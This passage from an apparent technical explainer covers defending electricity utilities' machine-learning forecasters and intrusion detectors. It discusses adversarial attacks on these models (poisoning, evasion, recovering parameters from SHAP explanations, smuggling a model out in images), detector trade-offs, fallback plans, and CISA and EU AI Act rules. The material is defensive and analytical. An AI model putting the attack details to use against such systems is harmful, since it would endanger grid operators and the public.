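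Authentication, query limits, data cleaning, adversarial training and computation limits each work against only some attacks, so a utility needs several of them. It also has to separate the model from the grid equipment. CISA advises utilities to push data out of the control network to the model and to give the model no lasting connection back. This keeps an intruder who takes over a forecasting model from using it to reach a breaker. But a model behind a one-way link cannot send its answers to the equipment either, so a person has to act on them. That works for a day-ahead forecast but not for a controller that has to relieve an overloaded line within seconds.

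### Protecting one property at the expense of another

Withdrawing a suspect model stops it from misleading anyone, but the utility then has to do without it. Let p be the probability that an attacker has compromised a forecaster. S is the amount a healthy forecaster saves each day compared with a simpler method, and C is the extra daily cost of relying on a compromised one. On average, the utility does better to withdraw the forecaster if

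pC > (1 − p)S

which means p is above S/(S + C). If S is $100,000 and C is $2 million, the utility should withdraw the forecaster once p passes about 5%. However, an attacker could exploit this caution by leaving signs of tampering without altering a single forecast. Each day of false suspicion would cost the utility $100,000.

Making an intrusion detector more sensitive catches more attacks but takes up more of the staff's time. Take the earlier detector that judges one-minute windows, with one attack a day and ten minutes to check each alarm. Suppose staff have only two hours a day for alarms and choose at random if there are too many:

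| Setting | Chance that the detector flags the attack | False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Chance that staff find the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 0.1% | 1.4 | 90% |
| Sensitive | 99% | 2% | 29 | 40% |

The sensitive setting is better only if the utility can spare about five hours a day for checking. CISA recommends comparing the expected false positives with the base rate of true positives, and in its example, a maintenance system must rarely raise false alarms.

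Some of CISA's other advice involves trade-offs. It recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems so that investigators can trace decisions, but an attacker who obtained the log could use it as labelled examples to train a surrogate. The utility should therefore keep the log on a computer that the detector can write to but not read from. CISA also recommends continuously updating models with new data, which gives an attacker more opportunities to poison them gradually. Holding new data back for a few weeks leaves time to discover tampering, but the model will adapt more slowly to real changes.

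Sharing recordings with outside analysts helps a utility recognise attacks, but an intruder can use the same channel to smuggle out a stolen model. Sánchez Collado hid short messages in images of network traffic, and in most tests the detectors remained as accurate as before. The dissertation suggests comparing each image with a stored fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But it also assumes that the intruder has altered the program that makes the images, in which case the fingerprint would match the altered image. The utility would instead have to recreate the image from the original traffic on a separate computer.

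### What explanations give away

CISA advises operators to ask for AI outputs that come with an explanation of how the system reached them. These explanations can expose a badly trained model, such as the Sampled Values detector that relied on the absolute time of a message.

With a simple model, however, an explanation can also reveal the parameters. The earlier logistic regression has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the first feature contributes 1.2 to the log-odds and the second contributes −0.4. Anyone who knows the input can divide each contribution by its feature to get the two weights. The detector's probability of 0.786 corresponds to log-odds of 1.3, and subtracting the two contributions leaves the constant, 0.5. One explained answer therefore reveals as much as three unexplained ones. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average input, so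 an attacker would need two explained answers.

Explanations of a more complicated model show attackers which inputs to alter, though they reveal its parameters less directly. Sánchez and colleagues surveyed 34 grid studies, and only one, the Modbus study whose results they could repeat, used explanations for this purpose. Sánchez Collado's later dissertation concludes that explanations systematically help attackers. The best support for this is the poisoning of the Sampled Values detector, where using explanations to choose which features to alter worked much better than chance.

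In these experiments, the attacker computed the explanations from the target model or a surrogate, so a utility could not have stopped the attack by hiding its own explanations. Hiding them matters more against someone who has access to the explanations but not the model, such as an intruder on an operator's workstation.

The dissertation leaves defences for explanations to future work, but suggests disclosing explanations selectively, obscuring them or adding randomness. A utility could tell operators in words which two inputs mattered most and show the exact contributions only to engineers. Random noise would help only if the same input always produced the same noisy explanation. Otherwise, an attacker could repeat the query and average out the noise. Noise would also make explanations less useful to engineers, and CISA already considers it an open question whether explanation tools are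 adequate for industrial systems.

### Randomising a device address

Sánchez Collado tested a defence intended to make a detector less dependent on one influential input. Each Modbus message carries an address, a number identifying the device it is meant for, and the laboratory's detector relied on this address more than on any other feature. The defence would place a proxy between the devices and the computers that contact them. The proxy would invent a new address for every connection and translate it back before forwarding the messages, so the address would no longer help to distinguish attacks from normal traffic.

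The table shows the accuracy of four detectors. The first two learned from labelled attacks, and the other two are unsupervised, meaning that they look for unusual traffic without such labels:

| Detector | Fixed addresses | Random addresses | Random addresses and deliberate evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random forest | 99% | 95% | 13% |
| Isolation forest | 87% | 47% | Not reported |
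| One-class support vector machine | 48% | 26% | Not reported |

The unsupervised detectors probably raised many more false alarms because every new address registered as unusual. A defence meant to protect the integrity of one detector could therefore make another unavailable. Training the unsupervised detectors on traffic with random addresses might help, but the dissertation reports no such test.

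Even the random forest's 95% is less reassuring than it looks, because about 97% of the instances in the full dataset are normal. If the test data had the same mix, a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored higher.

The dissertation overstates the benefit in places. It says that reliance on the address "collapses", but the random forest's average SHAP value for the address fell only from 0.021 to 0.019, still the highest of the six features. The value for payload length rose from 0.002 to 0.014. The chapter's list of findings also gives about 95% accuracy under adversarial changes, but accuracy in the evasion test was 13%. Sánchez Collado acknowledges that the defence needs others alongside it, such as adversarial training.

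A working proxy would also affect availability, because it adds a small delay to each message and, if it fails, nobody can reach the devices behind it. A backup proxy would need the same list of address translations. The defence would change nothing if the detector sat between the proxy and the devices, where it would see the true addresses. On the other side of the proxy, the detector could no longer check messages against a list of each device's usual address.

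### Rules that need no learning

Some detection tasks may not need a learning model. Sánchez Collado gives the example of a man-in-the-middle attack on a local network. Computers on such a network keep a table that pairs each device's network address with the hardware address of its network card. An intruder who wants to read or alter traffic can falsely claim the network address of a device such as the substation's gateway. A simple program can raise an alarm when one network address appears with two hardware addresses, or when a device announces a pairing that contradicts the table.

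This rule has no training data to poison and no parameters to steal, and checking it takes almost no computation. A rule that works against this kind of attack would clearly improve on the two Modbus classifiers described earlier, which missed nearly all the man-in-the-middle instances even without evasion.

The dissertation leaves measuring the rule's success to future work. Replacing a broken network card would also trigger the rule, although this rarely happens in a substation. The rule would not catch an intruder who took over the gateway, because no pairing would change. Rules are most useful for attacks that break a requirement an engineer can write down, while learned detectors may be better at recognising subtle changes in measurements.

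### Falling back from a load forecaster

CISA advises utilities to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems if performance or safety becomes inadequate. It does not suggest figures, but a utility can derive them from the forecasting model's past errors. Suppose the errors in the daily peak forecast average zero, with a standard deviation of 150 megawatts. A limit of 450 megawatts, or three standard deviations, would rarely trigger a false alarm.

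An attacker who lowered every forecast by 150 megawatts would usually stay within the daily limit. But if errors on different days are independent, the average of nine daily errors has a standard deviation of only 50 megawatts, so the limit for that average is 150 megawatts. The attacker's steady bias would reach it after about nine days. The utility needs the daily limit to catch large errors and the average to catch small, persistent ones.

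Both checks are possible only once actual demand is known. To catch a wrong forecast earlier, planners can compare it with one from a simpler method. If the difference is suspicious, they usually have hours to investigate, so a person can decide whether to withdraw the model. The utility should name that person in advance and needs the power to switch off a vendor's forecaster. CISA recommends contracts that let the operator enable or disable AI features.

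A simple replacement forecast starts with demand on a similar day and adjusts it for temperature. If last Tuesday's peak was 8,600 megawatts at 80°F, and demand rises by 60 megawatts per degree in hot weather, the forecast for this Tuesday at 86°F is 8,960 megawatts. The replacement must not depend on data that an attacker may have altered. If the weather forecast is suspect, planners should leave out the temperature adjustment and schedule more reserve.

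If the replacement's errors have a standard deviation of 350 megawatts, a reserve of two standard deviations would be 700 megawatts instead of 300. At an assumed $10 per megawatt per hour, the extra 400 megawatts would cost $96,000 a day, close to the $100,000 in the earlier example.

The replacement could be good enough for weeks in settled weather, but a heatwave might make it inadequate within a day. If it were 10°F hotter than on the comparison day, an unadjusted forecast would be 600 megawatts too low, leaving only 100 of the 700 megawatts to cover all other errors. An attacker who can force a utility to withdraw its forecaster would therefore probably wait for unusual weather. A second weather service or the utility's own thermometers could help planners adjust the forecast.

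CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Planners can avoid this by preparing the simple forecast every day, even while the learning model is in use. They can also compare the two forecasts to spot errors.

Before restoring the model, the utility has to find out what went wrong. If the only problem was a false weather feed, the utility should replace the feed, because retraining the forecaster would not help. If an intruder may have altered the training data, the utility needs a version of the model trained before the intrusion. Suppose the intruder gained access on 10 March, the utility discovered this on 20 April, and engineers retrain the model on the first of each month. The version from 1 March is the last one the intruder could not have poisoned through the training data.

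CISA recommends keeping a "known good state" that shows when to restore from a backup. The backup should include the training data and the program as well as the model, with their fingerprints stored on a computer the intruder could not reach. Engineers should copy the logs before restoring anything, since resetting equipment erased them at one of the Polish plants. They can then add the demand data recorded since the backup, once they have checked it against generation and net imports. Running the restored forecaster alongside the simple method for a couple of weeks would show whether its errors are back within the old limits.

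### Falling back from an intrusion detector

A failed intrusion detector is harder to notice because silence usually means nothing is wrong. Staff can test it by feeding it copies of 20 known attack records every day, without sending them over the live network. If the detector normally catches 95% of such records, it should miss about one a day, and five or more misses in one day would happen by chance only about once a year. The test would reveal general damage, but not a backdoor or a new disguise absent from the test records.

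The attacker may want the utility to withdraw the detector, so the utility could require a second person to approve the decision. If the detector only raises alarms, it can keep running in the background after staff stop relying on it, and its records may help investigators. If it can block messages, staff should remove that ability first, because a compromised detector could block legitimate commands.

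A list of permitted messages can take over some of the learning model's checks. If a station computer needs to send four kinds of command to each of 12 relays, the list has 48 entries, and a program can raise an alarm for any other message. The rule against false network addresses can run alongside it. However, neither would catch an intruder who controls the station computer and sends a permitted command at the wrong moment.

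The utility could guard against this by suspending remote maintenance and having operators confirm each switching command by phone. That may work for a few quiet days, but during a storm with 100 switching operations, three-minute confirmations would take five hours in total. The utility should therefore decide beforehand which commands can skip confirmation in an emergency, even though an intruder could exploit the exceptions.

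Restoring the detector from a backup repairs damaged files but does not undo a confidentiality violation, because an attacker who has copied the detector could still practise on the copy to prepare attacks against the restored version. Engineers should train a new detector with different features or a different type of model, since attacks developed on one model work less well on a model that differs from it. They should train it on traffic recorded before the intrusion. If the utility has installed new devices since then, engineers will have to record those devices' normal traffic on a separate network before the detector can cover them.

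### What official texts advise and require

CISA and its partner agencies describe their guidance as voluntary, and it does not replace existing legal duties. For North American utilities, those duties include the mandatory cybersecurity standards written by NERC, which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's grid. CISA also refers readers to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. According to CISA, current international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than the systems that run physical processes.

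According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such systems. An alarm assistant could therefore summarise alarms but should not decide whether to open a breaker.

The EU has a binding rule, Article 15 of its AI Act, which covers only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table compares it with CISA's guidance:

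| Goal | CISA's guidance | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Control who can see training data, and find out how vendors use and store it | Measures against confidentiality attacks, where appropriate |
| Integrity | Test models outside live systems, monitor inputs and outputs, and check answers against other sensors | Measures against poisoning and evasion, where appropriate |
| Availability | Prepare to return to manual operation or traditional automation | Resilience to errors and faults, which may include backup or fail-safe plans |

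Article 15 also requires designers to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, in models that continue learning. It does not name sponge attacks, but they seem to fall under its requirement that outsiders not be able to alter a system's performance. Backup plans are only one permitted way to achieve robustness, so a high-risk system would not automatically need one.

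### Which grid models the AI Act covers

The duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act and, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), moved the duties' starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if somebody substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

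Many grid models may fall outside the Act. It treats an AI system in the electricity supply as high-risk only if the system is a "safety component". The amendment narrowed this term to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, although a system whose failure would endanger people still counts. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, the government must also have designated the utility as a critical entity. The same model could therefore be high-risk at one utility but not at another.

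The draft excludes both of the models used as examples here from the high-risk category. It excludes a demand forecaster if other systems handle the core safety functions, and it excludes systems that only monitor a grid's networks for cyberattacks. If this reading stands, Article 15 will not require a utility to protect either model against evasion or poisoning. The reading also weakens Sánchez Collado's argument that the Act will make utilities produce explanations that attackers can exploit, because the intrusion detectors in the dissertation would probably be exempt. Utilities may still want explanations for their own reasons.

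Other examples are harder to apply. The draft classifies a system as high-risk if it looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions, such as grid stability. But the European Commission also describes a system that finds anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, and says that this system has no direct safety function. A vendor could plausibly describe the same product as either system.

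The draft also exempts a system that warns the control room of coming outages, partly because a wrong warning would not cause an outage. This reason does not cover an integrity attack that stops the system from warning of a real outage. The Commission's better reason is that the system is only one of several precautions and the grid can operate safely without it. That remains true only if the other precautions work independently and staff still know how to use them.

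These classifications could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy.

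Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the other standards for high-risk systems were still under development. Suppliers therefore still have no official standard for judging whether a grid model's robustness is "appropriate".
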